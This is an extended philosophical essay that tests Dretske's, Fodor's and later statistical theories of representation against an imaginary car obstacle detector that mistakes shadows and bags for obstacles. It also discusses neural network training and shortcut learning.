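Another of Dretske's ideas suits a vehicle with several sensors. Information about voltage can reach a voltmeter's pointer by only one route, so the pointer's position also carries information about every step along that route. "This is why voltmeters do not believe anything", he wrote. According to Garson, Dretske argued in 1986 that if a creature has only one way of detecting something, we have no principled reason to say that its internal state is about something distant. If either a sight or a sound can produce the state by itself, the state is not about the sight, because the sound would have produced it too, and for the same reason it is not about the sound. The obvious candidate is then the source of both.

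Whether a vehicle meets this condition depends on how its software combines the sensors. If either the camera or the radar can set the symbol alone, a token carries neither the information that the camera found something nor the information that the radar did. In Akula and colleagues' golf cart, both sensors had to agree. Every confirmed target implies both a radar return and a sufficient share of edge pixels, so the output carries information about both readings, just as the voltmeter's pointer carries information about the current. Software that merges the readings into one score can fall in between, if strong evidence from one sensor can make up for weak evidence from the other.

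This makes Dretske's two requirements hard to meet together. If either sensor can set the symbol, the symbol is more plausibly about the road, but it is also subject to both sensors' false alarms. Requiring the sensors to agree removes false alarms but ties the symbol to particular readings. Even then, the symbol would not satisfy the definition in practice. Suppose a radar check removed all 100 tokens caused by shadows and all but one of the 99 caused by bags, without losing any obstacles. The probability of an obstacle given a token would be 980/981, but the symbol would still not carry the information that an obstacle is present, because the definition requires a probability of 1.

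Even with two independent routes, "the camera or the radar found something" has a probability of 1 given a token. Dretske's answer, which Garson defends, is that some animals keep learning new signs. A kangaroo rat that recognizes rattlesnakes by sight and sound may learn to recognize them by smell too. The list of stimuli then grows, but the snake remains the common factor. So if the state's content stays the same, that content is the snake. Ryder doubts that it must stay the same, since people often change a concept as they learn, as when they come to distinguish mass from weight.

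The answer also depends on the detector's ability to learn new signs of obstacles while the car is in use, which many detectors lack. If the makers fix a network's connection strengths before release, the list of readings that set the symbol is long but closed until engineers install a new version.

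## Can a weaker statistical rule pick out obstacles alone?

No practical detector meets Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1, and most later statistical theories drop it. Under these theories, a symbol means the condition it is most closely tied to, even if imperfectly. Roche and Sober classified such rules and tested whether any of them could solve both the disjunction problem and the distality problem. Each rule determines a symbol's meaning solely from a list of conditions that can cause the symbol and the probabilities that connect them to it. The probabilities have to be objective, because probabilities that measured someone's degree of belief would already assume that beliefs have content.

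The rules come in four kinds. A maximum-probability rule requires a probability of 1. A raised-probability rule requires only that the token and the condition make each other more likely. A highest-probability rule picks the most probable condition, and a highest-confirmation rule picks the one whose probability rises most.

We can read each rule from symbol to world, as being about the probability of an obstacle given a token, or from world to symbol, as being about the probability of a token given an obstacle. These probabilities can differ greatly. In the imaginary detector, few tokens come from bags, even though a bag almost always produces a token. The table gives the figures for each candidate, where the gain is the candidate's probability given a token minus its overall probability.

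| Candidate content | Overall probability | Probability given a token | Gain | Probability of a token, given the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.100 | 0.831 | +0.731 | 0.980 |
| Shadow | 0.200 | 0.085 | −0.115 | 0.050 |
| Bag | 0.010 | 0.084 | +0.074 | 0.990 |
| Obstacle or shadow | 0.300 | 0.916 | +0.616 | 0.360 |
| Obstacle or bag | 0.110 | 0.915 | +0.805 | 0.981 |
| Shadow or bag | 0.210 | 0.169 | −0.041 | 0.095 |
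| Obstacle, shadow or bag | 0.310 | 1.000 | +0.690 | 0.380 |

### From the symbol to the road

Lowering the probability Dretske requires from 1 to, for example, 0.8 would admit "obstacle", but it would also admit every disjunction that includes obstacles. A threshold of 0.9 would exclude "obstacle" but still admit the disjunctions. Choosing the most probable content doesn't help either, because a disjunction is always at least as probable as each of its parts. That rule selects "obstacle, shadow or bag", as Dretske's did.

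A raised-probability rule, on which content is just positive correlation, obviously allows misrepresentation, as Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) point out in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*. The symbol could mean "obstacle" even though 17 per cent of its tokens occur without one. The rule also excludes "shadow", whose probability falls from 0.20 to 0.085 when the symbol is set. But it admits five of the seven candidates at once, including "bag" and "obstacle or shadow". A token caused by a bag would then be false under one of the symbol's contents and true under another. Roche and Sober know of nobody who defends this rule on its own, and include it partly because it might be useful in combination with others.

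"Obstacle or bag" has the largest gain, 0.805, compared with 0.731 for "obstacle" and 0.690 for "obstacle, bag or shadow". When two conditions never occur together, the gain of their disjunction is the sum of their gains. Bags add 0.074 and shadows subtract 0.115. The rule therefore includes every kind of cause that sets the symbol more often than the average situation does, which here means more than 11.8 per cent of the time.

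This rule makes some progress by excluding shadows in general, but it includes them again under a narrower description. Shadows of the kind that set the symbol make up 1 per cent of situations but 8.5 per cent of tokens, so their gain is positive and they join the disjunction. The condition that matches the tokens exactly has the highest possible gain, 0.882, and if the symbol means that condition, no token is false.

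### From the road to the symbol

None of the seven candidates produces a token with a probability of 1, so a rule that requires a probability of 1 from candidate to token gives the symbol no content. A rule that picks the candidate with the highest probability is more promising. A disjunction's probability is the average of its parts' probabilities, weighted by how common each part is, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. "Obstacle or shadow" scores only 0.36 because most shadows don't activate the symbol.

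Unfortunately, the rule picks "bag", which scores 0.99 against 0.98 for "obstacle". If that is the symbol's content, 1,080 of its 1,179 tokens are false, including every token caused by a real obstacle. If bags set the symbol only 90 times in 100, the rule picks "obstacle", and "obstacle or bag" scores 0.973. The rule would still pick "obstacle" if bags set the symbol 97 times in 100 instead of 99, but it is hard to believe that the symbol's meaning depends on a difference of two bags.

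Roche and Sober also list a rule on which the symbol means whatever most increases the probability of a token. This rule subtracts the same 0.118 from every candidate's score, so their order stays the same. It therefore always agrees with the previous rule, although Roche and Sober count the two separately.

Robert Rupert's *The Best Test Theory of Extension* (1999) proposes a theory close to the highest-probability rule. It holds that certain basic mental symbols refer to the natural kind that is most efficient at causing them. Rupert measures efficiency by a success rate, the number of times members of a kind have caused the symbol divided by the number of times they have caused any symbol. Perhaps only 5 per cent of someone's "horse" thoughts are caused by horses, since conversation and reasoning cause the rest. But when a horse makes this person think of anything, it is nearly always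 "horse", whereas a cow seldom has that effect, even on a dark night.

The success rate depends on what other symbols the system has. If "obstacle_ahead" is the network's only symbol, the 20 missed obstacles and the 1,900 shadows that left it off caused no symbol, so they drop out of the calculation. Obstacles, shadows and bags all have a success rate of 100 per cent. If the network also has a symbol "road_clear", which it sets whenever "obstacle_ahead" is off, the rates become 98, 5 and 99 per cent. Adding an output for clear roads would therefore change the meaning of the output for obstacles.

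On Rupert's account, if several kinds have roughly equal success rates, well above all others, the symbol refers to all of them. With "road_clear" in place, "obstacle_ahead" therefore refers to both obstacles and bags, provided that both are natural kinds. This is less strange than referring to bags alone, but it makes the 99 tokens caused by bags true.

### Frequent false alarms and better mimics

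Marius Usher's *A statistical referential theory of content* (2001) presents a related theory that bases representation on the ranking of conditional probabilities instead of a fixed threshold. Usher restates the theory in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (2004). For a symbol to represent an item, the item must be able to cause the symbol, and the symbol must carry more information about that item than about any other. Usher compares several items for one symbol by the probability of the symbol given each item, and several symbols for one item by the probability of the item given each symbol.

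Asking the questions this way round matters for a nervous animal that often thinks "danger" when there is none. Most of its "danger" thoughts have harmless causes, but real danger may still be more likely than anything else to produce the thought. Similarly, if there were 20,000 shadows instead of 2,000, and 5 per cent still set the symbol, they would cause 1,000 tokens, more than the 980 caused by obstacles. But each shadow would be no more likely than before to set the symbol, so Usher's method ignores how common shadows are. This seems right, since a sunny month with more shadows should not change what the symbol means.

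Usher also denies that an error must be a malfunction. Brains process information noisily, so a well-functioning system will sometimes classify things wrongly. This fairly describes a detector whose makers chose its threshold to balance misses against false alarms. But the method still selects "bag" in the example, because a token makes a bag 8.4 times as probable as before and an obstacle 8.3 times as probable.

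The comparison between symbols doesn't correct this. Suppose the network also has a symbol "litter", which only bags set. A bag is then more probable given "litter" than given "obstacle_ahead", so "obstacle_ahead" cannot mean "bag". Bags are still more likely than obstacles to set "obstacle_ahead", so it cannot mean "obstacle" either and would mean nothing.

The philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith developed a similar view for the brain. In *How Neurons Mean*, Eliasmith (2000) notes that much of neuroscience assumes something like the crude causal theory, and objects that a neural state has far too many causes to represent them all. He instead proposes the statistical dependence hypothesis, on which a state refers to the set of causes it depends on most strongly across all stimuli. Eliasmith (2005) adds that content also depends on how later processing in the brain decodes the state.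 This may help with brains, but the controller in the example treats every token alike, so its processing does not separate obstacles from bags.

Artiga and Sebastián object to theories of this kind in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, and one of their examples closely resembles the drifting bag. Predators avoid the dronefly, a harmless insect, because it looks and flies like a honeybee. If the mimicry is good enough, a dronefly may trigger the predator's "bee" state at least as reliably as a bee does. The statistical theories then imply that the state doesn't mean "bee". But if it meant "dronefly", we couldn't explain why the predator passes up harmless prey. Similarly, if "obstacle_ahead" meant "bag", we couldn't explain why engineers had connected it to the brakes.

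Rupert had considered a similar case, in which female animals respond most readily to males of another species but still produce enough offspring with their own. He doubted that the females' symbol must refer only to males of their own species, since the mistakes do little harm. Braking for a bag is arguably also harmless in most cases. That may make "obstacle or bag" an acceptable reading of the detector's output, but it doesn't support "bag" alone.

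### Narrower conditions and natural kinds

The symbol's probability given a disjunction is an average of its probabilities given the disjuncts, so the highest-probability rule, read from world to symbol, favours narrow conditions. If some obstacles set the symbol more dependably than others, the condition covering only those obstacles scores higher than "obstacle". Suppose again that the 20 missed obstacles are all low and grey. "Obstacle of a kind the detector catches" then scores 980 out of 980, higher than every candidate in the table. Every token caused by a shadow or a bag would still be false.

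The condition "shadow of the sort that sets the symbol" also scores 100 out of 100. The rule requires a single winner, so this tie leaves the symbol with no content. Splitting conditions finely enough always produces such ties.

Rupert discusses a version of this objection in which stereotypical tigers cause the thought "tiger" more reliably than tigers in general. He first replies that stereotypical tigers are not a natural kind, so they are not candidates for what the symbol refers to. He also replies that if the two groups have roughly equal success rates, the symbol refers to both, which together are all tigers. This second reply restores the missed obstacles, since 98 per cent is close to 100, but any tolerance wide enough to do so also includes bags, which are at 99 per cent.

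The rule therefore depends heavily on its restriction to natural kinds. For Rupert, these are the kinds that scientists in successful fields find interesting and useful, leaving out fields that explain things by appeal to thoughts and meanings. He gives two reasons for considering only natural kinds, both of which exclude "horse, or cow on a dark night". The first is that a theory that tries to explain reference in natural-scientific terms should start with the kinds that scientists already recognize. The second is that psychologists can explain more if they assume that people's terms for natural kinds refer to uniform kinds.

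They probably exclude "obstacle" too, because obstacles have so little in common. Obstacles seem similar to Rupert's own example of an unnatural kind, which is every solid object that has ever shattered a car's windshield. He says that one can define that group in purely physical terms, but that no science has a use for it.

Some natural kinds may depend on relations. Rupert mentions that "predator" may be a kind in evolutionary biology, even though predators differ greatly in their bodies. Vehicle engineers could say that "obstacle" plays a similar part in their theories, but what counts as an obstacle depends on what people want from a journey. A car could drive over a hedgehog without being damaged, so whether the hedgehog is an obstacle depends partly on which harms matter.

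A better candidate for a natural kind is "physical object", which Rupert uses as an example of what an infant's earliest symbols might refer to. But bags are physical objects, so with that content the tokens caused by bags are true. The restriction to natural kinds thus replaces the disjunction "obstacle or bag" with a single kind that covers the same situations.

### Why the image wins

All these calculations compare conditions on the road. The distality problem brings in the image, and here the difficulty is mathematical. Call an image that scores above the threshold a qualifying image. Once we know whether the camera has produced one, learning that there is an obstacle does not change the probability of a token. Statisticians say that the image screens off the obstacle from the token. The probability of a token given an obstacle is therefore

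P(token | obstacle) = P(qualifying image | obstacle) × P(token | qualifying image) + P(no qualifying image | obstacle) × P(token | no qualifying image).

In the example, the probability of a token given an obstacle is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0, or 0.98. This is a weighted average of the probability of a token with a qualifying image and the probability without one. It can't be higher than the larger of the two, and it is lower if obstacles sometimes fail to produce a qualifying image. Noise later in the chain doesn't change this. If a software fault lost one token in ten, the probability given a qualifying image would fall to 0.9, and the probability given an obstacle would fall to 0.882.

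Roche and Sober prove that the nearer cause also ranks higher when we compare gains in probability. Here the image has a gain of 0.882 and the obstacle 0.731. Causes farther out along the chain have even smaller gains, because each link screens off the ones before it.

Of the seven rules, only the one that picks the condition with the highest probability given the symbol can select the condition at the right distance over a nearer cause. In Roche and Sober's example, the right condition has a probability of 0.676 given the symbol, and the nearer cause has a probability of 0.632. This can happen because the symbol sometimes occurs without the nearer cause, and the right condition is more common overall and is present on many of those occasions. The imaginary detector sets its symbol only when there is a qualifying image, so in that case the rule selects the image.

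### No rule solves both problems

Roche and Sober use a lenient test. A rule can handle the disjunction problem if, for at least one set of probabilities, it selects a condition X over both "X or Y" and Y. It can handle the distality problem if, for at least one set, it selects X over both a nearer and a more distant cause. The probabilities need not be realistic. Roche and Sober call failing such a test a "death blow" and passing it a minor victory. The table combines their results with the verdicts for the imaginary detector and excludes the image and the finer conditions as candidates.

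| Rule | Verdict in the example | Can handle disjunction? | Can handle distality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition has probability 1 given a token | Obstacle, shadow or bag | No | No |
| Token has probability 1 given the condition | None | Yes | No |
| Token and condition raise each other's probability | Five candidates at once | Yes | No |
| Condition has the highest probability given a token | Obstacle, shadow or bag | No | Yes |
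| Token has the highest probability given the condition | Bag | Yes | No |
| Token most increases the condition's probability | Obstacle or bag | Yes | No |
| Condition most increases the token's probability | Bag | Yes | No |

No rule has a "yes" in both of the last two columns, and none selects "obstacle" alone for this detector.

Some of the successes with disjunction are also slight. The rule based on a condition's gain can exclude Y only if the symbol makes Y less likely, as it does with shadows. If the symbol makes both X and Y more likely, as it does with obstacles and bags, their gains add up and the rule always selects the disjunction.

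Roche and Sober then combine the seven rules in every possible way. Of the 240 combinations, 120 require a condition to satisfy several rules at once, and 120 require it to satisfy at least one of several. Two of the rules always agree, so at most 114 of the combinations differ. None of them handles both problems. A combination of the first kind that includes the only rule able to handle distality cannot choose "obstacle" over a disjunction, because that rule never does. Combinations of the second kind also accept the disjunction or the image as content.

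### Correlation, mutual information and a squared measure

Roche and Sober consider three solutions, one of which is to weaken the rules so that each gives only a sufficient or only a necessary condition for meaning. If a rule gives only a sufficient condition, it can never exclude a rival meaning, so it solves neither problem. If it gives only a necessary condition, it succeeds and fails in exactly the same cases as the full rule.

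Another option is to use a better measure of correlation. Fodor said that the symbol correlates best with the whole disjunction, but he was using "correlation" for a single conditional probability. The standard correlation coefficient also takes account of how often a condition occurs without the symbol. In the example, it is 0.89 for "obstacle", 0.94 for "obstacle or bag", 0.55 for all three, and 1 for the image. So the whole disjunction no longer has the highest correlation, but "obstacle" still has a lower one than "obstacle or bag" and the image.

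Mutual information measures how much we learn, on average, about one set of alternatives from another. Roche and Sober's rule uses it to find the set of alternatives that shares the most information with the symbol's being on or off. The rule then picks the member of that set whose probability a token of the symbol raises by the largest factor. For the detector, the presence or absence of an obstacle shares 0.37 bits with the symbol. The four rows of the original table share 0.45 bits, so the rule selects them over the first set and then picks "bag" from among them. But the presence or absence of a qualifying image shares 0.52 bits, more than either. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, a theorem that the symbol can share no more information with a distant cause than with an intermediate link that screens that cause off from the symbol.

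Roche and Sober see some promise in changing how we measure the gain. We can square a condition's probability given a token and its overall probability before subtracting the second from the first. The resulting rule passes both of their tests, but they do not recommend it. They see no reason to square the probabilities rather than cube them. The rule also fails a slightly harder version of the disjunction problem, in which both X and Y make the symbol more likely. They take its success only as evidence that purely probabilistic theories need not all fail.

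For the imaginary detector, the squared rule does worse than the one it replaces. "Obstacle" scores 0.681, "obstacle or bag" 0.825 and "obstacle, shadow or bag" 0.904. Squaring gives more weight to a candidate's probability given a token, which favours the full disjunction even though a token makes shadows less likely. A rule that can work for some probabilities may be of little use for those of a real system.

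In their companion paper *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, Roche and Sober ask what evidence could support one hypothesis about content over another. They use the Akaike Information Criterion, a statistical rule that favours models that fit the data but penalizes extra adjustable parameters, because a complicated model may fit past observations perfectly and predict new ones badly. Applied to the detector, the criterion might favour "it reports obstacles and sometimes errs" over a long list of the exact shadows and bags that have set it off. That would give an engineer good reason to describe the symbol as meaning "obstacle". But Roche and Sober expressly leave aside what makes such a description correct, which a theory of original content has to explain.

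### Adding a function

Artiga and Sebastián think the trouble is relying on statistics alone. They raise the distality problem with a brain area that responds to faces. Its activity probably depends more closely on activity earlier in the visual system than on faces, so a statistical theory implies that the area represents another part of the brain. Roche and Sober reply that this objection asserts the crucial statistical claim without proving it, but they agree with its conclusion, and their proof supplies the missing argument. The proof also covers Usher's pair of comparisons, because the comparison between symbols doesn't stop the nearer cause from winning the comparison between items.

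Eliasmith has suggested excluding any cause linked to the representation by an internal computation. This is attractive for a detector because the boundary of the computation is fairly clear. The software computes the symbol from the image, so the image is excluded, while the obstacle still counts because light and optics connect it to the image. But the pattern of light that reaches the lens is also outside the software, so it still counts too, and it screens off the obstacle just as the image does. Artiga and Sebastián raise the same difficulty about light reaching the eye. They add that computations are often defined as operations on representations, in which case the proposal assumes what it is supposed to explain.

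They also object that these theories do not allow for redundancy. On Usher's method, only the symbol that makes a thing most probable can mean that thing. Suppose a car has a camera and a radar, each with its own obstacle symbol. If an obstacle is 83 per cent likely given the camera's symbol and 90 per cent likely given the radar's, the camera's symbol cannot mean "obstacle". Yet the purpose of fitting two sensors is to have two reports about the same thing. Relaxing the method to allow near ties would help only if the two sensors were about equally reliable.

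The harm done by mistakes might offer another way to separate obstacles from bags. Rupert reports that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argued that the most useful kind of reliability depends on how much harm each mistake does. An animal that loses little by attacking the wrong thing should respond to anything that might be prey, while one that could be killed by a mistake should wait until it is nearly certain. Godfrey-Smith suggested that a symbol refers to whatever the creature responds to with the right balance of errors, given the harm each would do. Rupert rejects this for people, because a human thought seldom leads automatically to one action. His objection doesn't apply to a braking system, in which a token leads directly to braking. Harm also distinguishes obstacles from bags in a way that frequencies do not, since failing to brake for a bag does no harm.

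But a theory that uses costs is no longer purely statistical, because costs are not probabilities. The same is true of Artiga and Sebastián's own suggestion to appeal to a state's function. A state might have the function of representing something distant even if it is more closely correlated with something near. They acknowledge that someone would have to define this function and show that it selects the right link in the chain, and that even then it would be unclear whether information still played an important role in the theory.

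## Does training fix what the symbol means?

Dretske required a perfect correlation only during the learning period, when a symbol acquires its content. His idea seems to suit neural networks, since engineers train them on labelled examples and then stop.

Dretske illustrates the idea with a child who is learning what a bird is. A teacher shows the child birds and other things, giving feedback, until a structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the aeroplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry information about birds, so the child has a false belief. Dretske compares this structure to blue ink on a map, which means water even where the mapmaker has made a mistake. Mapmakers give the ink its role by convention, whereas the child's structure has to get its role from learning.

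### From the lesson to the training run

To train a detector, engineers collect images and annotators label each one, for example with 1 for an obstacle and 0 for a clear road. The network turns an image into a score *p* between 0 and 1, and a formula called the loss measures how far the score is from the label *y*. A common choice is

loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

If a shadow is labelled 0, the loss is about 2.3 when the network gives it a score of 0.9 and about 0.1 when the score is 0.1. An algorithm calculates how much each of the network's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) contributed to the loss, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. After many passes through the images, the engineers freeze the weights and install the network in cars.

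| Dretske's child | The detector |
|---|---|
| The teacher shows birds and other things | Engineers supply labelled images |
| The child calls a bat a bird | The network gives a shadow a high score |
| The teacher corrects the child | The loss is high, and the algorithm adjusts the weights |
| The child reliably picks out birds | The scores match the labels |
| The lessons end | Engineers freeze the weights |
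| The child calls an aeroplane a bird | A shadow on the road sets "obstacle_ahead" |

If the comparison holds, the symbol acquired the content "obstacle" in training, and the tokens that shadows and bags cause on the road are false. One difference is that training seldom ends with a perfect match between scores and labels. Engineers may also choose the threshold after freezing the weights, and the learning period would then have to include that choice.

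### When does learning end?

Fodor called the proposal "ingenious but hopeless". He objected that there is no moment at which a child stops learning to use a symbol and starts using it in earnest. The boundary matters because the same response to an aeroplane would help to fix the content of "bird" during learning but would be a mistake afterwards.

This objection is weaker for a detector with frozen weights than for a child, because engineers can say exactly when the weights last changed. But suppose the makers collect false alarms from cars on the road, label them as clear and train a new version on them. The new version then learns from tokens that were errors in the old one. If we treat all the versions as one learner, learning never ends. It seems better to give each version its own learning period, though the symbol's meaning might then change with an update while the controller and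 its proof stayed the same.

Fodor also pointed out that the proposal covers only learned symbols, so it leaves no way for innate information to be false. The edge-counting check on Akula and colleagues' golf cart raises the same difficulty, because its rule is fixed rather than learned. Under the proposal, its 80 false alarms would not be false tokens, though identical responses from a trained network might be. Dretske could reply that the check has only content derived from its designers. But the designers of a trained network choose its labels, so the same could be said of its content.

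Another odd consequence of relying on history is that two identical networks can differ in content. Landau and Keren discuss Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that lightning creates by accident. A file of random numbers that happened to match a trained detector's weights would be a similar case. The two networks would respond identically to every image, but on this view only the trained one could be mistaken about a shadow. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but argues that it would gain some by learning from feedback, which a network with frozen weights cannot do.

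### Shadows that never appeared in training

Fodor's main objection would apply even if learning had a sharp end and the learner made no errors during it. Applied to a detector that never met a shadow in training, it runs as follows:

1. The symbol's content is whatever its tokens correlate with during training.
2. The correlation must be lawful, so it includes what would have set the symbol as well as what did.
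3. After training, a shadow sets the symbol.
4. The end of training did not change how the network responds, so the same shadow would have set the symbol if it had appeared just before.
5. Training therefore established a correlation with "obstacle or shadow", and the token is true.

The fourth step is a guess when applied to a child, but engineers can come close to confirming it for a detector. They can run the shadow image through the final weights, and the image will get the same score whether or not they have declared training finished.

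Dretske cannot easily reject the second step, because he needs lawful connections to exclude coincidences. Fodor adds that Dretske accepts a similar conclusion elsewhere. On a planet with two liquids that seem alike, H2O and a chemically different substance called XYZ, someone learns the word "water" from samples of XYZ alone. Dretske holds that this person's concept covers both liquids, because H2O would have produced the same response. If the concept can cover a liquid the learner never encountered, then a symbol's content can also include a shadow that was absent from training.

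The philosopher Kim Sterelny questioned whether mere possibilities should count against Dretske. Cash, in *The Problem of Misrepresentation Meets Connectionist Representations*, quotes the argument that a correlation can be reliable even if it could fail, since otherwise no physical device would be reliable. This is a good answer to freak events, such as a lightning strike on the camera, but it is less convincing for shadows, which are common on sunny roads and were missing from the training images only because of how someone chose them.

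Cash also considers counting only the things that have actually caused the symbol. If a girl has learned to recognize kangaroos but has never seen a wallaby, it seems odd to say her concept already includes wallabies. This restriction avoids the broad content that shadows satisfy when we also count what would have caused the symbol, but it makes a detector's content too narrow to cover ordinary obstacles. Suppose all the training images came from cloudy days and the only obstacles in them were cars and pedestrians. Dretske's rule picks the most specific information, so the symbol would mean "car or pedestrian under cloud", and a crate in sunshine would cause a false token.

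Cash ultimately prefers to describe the content by a common feature instead of a list. A girl whose lessons included only kangaroos and walruses might have learned "animal that hops on its back legs", which is also true of a wallaby. A detector might likewise have learned "dark shape with a sharp lower edge". This probably describes what such a network picks up more naturally than "obstacle or shadow" does, but many tokens caused by shadows would still be true.

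### Shadows that the makers labelled as clear

Suppose that the training images had the same mix as in the table for the imaginary detector. Annotators labelled all 2,000 shadows as clear, but 100 of them still set the symbol when training ended. The case for calling those tokens errors is much stronger here, because the algorithm repeatedly adjusted the network to lower the shadows' scores. Cash notes that if the girl had met wallabies and nobody had corrected her, we could happily say that her concept included them. By the same reasoning, a correction is some evidence that the concept excludes them.

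But Dretske's 1981 account depends on the correlation that training achieved, and in this training the symbol never correlated perfectly with obstacles. Either the symbol has not finished acquiring a content, or its content includes the 100 shadows. The account therefore fails to explain the error in the case where training provides the best evidence of one.

A network might instead respond correctly to every shadow in its training images but still respond wrongly to new ones. It would then meet Dretske's requirement for the training images, but Fodor's argument would apply to the new shadows, because they would have triggered the symbol if they had appeared during training.

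The question of what would have happened if a new shadow had appeared in training is ambiguous. If the engineers had only shown the image to the finished network, it would have set the symbol. If they had labelled the image as clear and trained on it, the weights would have changed, and the resulting network might have ignored the shadow. Fodor saw that Dretske could use the second case. The teacher would have corrected the response to a shadow but not to an obstacle, and perhaps this difference fixes the symbol's content.

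Fodor rejected this solution because it abandons Dretske's principle that correlations determine content, and because it relies on the teacher's intentions. Intentions already have content, so a theory of original content cannot presuppose them.

A defender might fairly reply that correction in training is mechanical for images in the training set, since their labels are in a file and the loss is arithmetic. But a shadow that nobody photographed has no label, and we can work out what label it would have received only by asking how the annotators understood "obstacle". Annotators who see only photographs will also sometimes mistake a dark shadow for an object, so their labels correlate better with "obstacle or something that looks like one in a photograph" than with "obstacle". The disjunction problem then arises for the labels too, unless the makers' instructions determine what the labels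 mean.

The drifting bags suggest a different training history, since 99 per cent of them set the symbol. If the training images had included many bags labelled as clear, we would expect a lower figure. More likely, the images included few bags, or the annotators labelled them as obstacles. In the second case, training reinforced the response, and even an account based on correction would include bags in the symbol's content.

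### The network that learned the weather

In a well-known story, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network succeeds on the training photographs and on others held back from training, but fails on a new set. Someone then notices that all the original photographs with tanks were taken in sunshine and all those without tanks under cloud, so the network has learned to recognize the weather rather than tanks.

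The tank incident probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions that disagree about the decade, the country, the number of photographs and whether the tanks appeared in sun or cloud. None leads back to a first-hand report. The story may have begun with a question by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email included in the blog post *machine learning and unintended consequences*, he recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting to the speaker that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed his suggestion. The talk may have been about a project of the early 1960s whose image processing removed differences in overall brightness.

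The story is still useful as a thought experiment. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who told it in 1992, remarked that one could equally well say the network had been using a different definition all along. This is very close to Fodor's objection, since the network's outputs on the new photographs would then show what it had learned and would not be mistakes.

Every sample of water that a child sees also contains oxygen, so one might ask why the child learns the concept of water and not that of oxygen. Dretske's test for such cases is to present the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If the child doesn't respond, the properties that cause the response are not the ones that carry information about oxygen. By the same test, the tank network's symbol never meant "tank", because the network would respond to a sunny forest without tanks.

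That seems right for a network that cannot find tanks at all. But the test also counts against "obstacle" as the content of "obstacle_ahead", because the imaginary detector sets the symbol on 5 per cent of roads that have shadows but no obstacles. Dretske allows that a learner may acquire only an approximation to the intended concept and refine it later. But if the detector has acquired only an approximation, the tokens that shadows cause may be true given the concept it has learned.

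### Accidental cues in real networks

Some image classifiers have relied on accidental cues. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes an older type of classifier that recognized horses by the copyright watermarks on their photographs. A neural network tested on the same collection used the horses themselves, though it may have relied on the sky to recognize aeroplanes. Another much-repeated example, a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, is misleading because researchers trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice.

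A change of images can also make a classifier less accurate without making it useless. In a 2011 experiment by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, a car classifier that was not a neural network scored 57 per cent on images from the collection it was trained on and 36 per cent on images from another. Engineers now often brighten and darken training images at random, which makes it harder for a network to rely on overall brightness. This should help less with shadows, because a shadow keeps its edges when the whole image gets brighter.

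Researchers call this kind of reliance shortcut learning. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) defines it as using a rule that predicts well in the training data but becomes unstable when conditions change. The most influential example is a 2019 study in which Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. People mostly classified the images by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, mostly used texture.

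That finding now looks doubtful. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2019 images had texture all over the background as well as on the object, which gave texture an advantage. Participants also chose their answers from icons that showed outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues instead disrupted one cue at a time in 800 photographs and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept.

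A standard network kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when texture was smoothed away, but only 28 per cent when the photographs were cut into small squares and shuffled, which destroys the contours of an object's parts. On the shuffled photographs, people kept 76 per cent and a network of the same design with more modern training kept 62 per cent, so the training method caused much of the weakness. A similar network had already classified most of the photographs with high confidence, so the figures may not hold for difficult images. The older view persists in *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning* (2025), which treats the texture bias as well documented.

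Neither experiment tested shadows on roads, where the difference between the two cues could matter. The road's texture continues through a shadow, so a network that relied on texture might ignore the shadow, while one that relied on local contours could mistake the shadow's edge for an object's.

The cue a system relies on does not by itself determine what its symbol means. People recognize dogs largely by their shape, but "dog" doesn't mean "dog-shaped thing". These experiments provide evidence about which images would trigger a symbol, including images that never appeared in training. If the images that would trigger a symbol fix its content, as Fodor's argument assumes, then the symbols of two networks with the same design could differ in content because the networks were trained by different methods, even if the same people labelled the same photographs for both.

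### Dretske's later account

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske revised his account so that a state means what it was recruited to indicate. If learning gives a state control over behaviour because the state indicates obstacles, it acquires the function of indicating obstacles, and it misrepresents when it occurs without one. The main objection is that a history of successful learning may not show which condition the state was recruited to indicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the same difficulty for functions that come from natural selection. Rabbits that freeze when they see dogs also freeze when they see things that look like dogs, and either sensitivity could explain why they survive. Defenders reply that only the dogs eat rabbits. This reply is hard to adapt to a detector trained on photographs, because no crate damaged a car during training. The weights changed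 only in response to the difference between scores and labels, and a shadow mislabelled as a crate would have changed them in the same way as a real crate.

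## Does the detector respond to shadows only because it responds to obstacles?

Fodor proposed his own solution to the disjunction problem in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990). The solution, which makes no use of a symbol's history, is that mistakes depend on correct responses but not vice versa. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence. A fox in bad light makes someone think "dog" only because it looks like a dog, and dogs make that person think "dog". If dogs stopped having this effect, foxes would stop too. But if the person learned to tell foxes from dogs, dogs would still cause the thought.

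### Three conditions for meaning

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, a symbol means X if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that Xs cause the symbol.
2. If anything other than an X causes the symbol, it does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a single time. It is not enough that one connection gave rise to the other in the past.

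Fodor offers these as sufficient conditions, so a symbol that fails them might still get its meaning in some other way.

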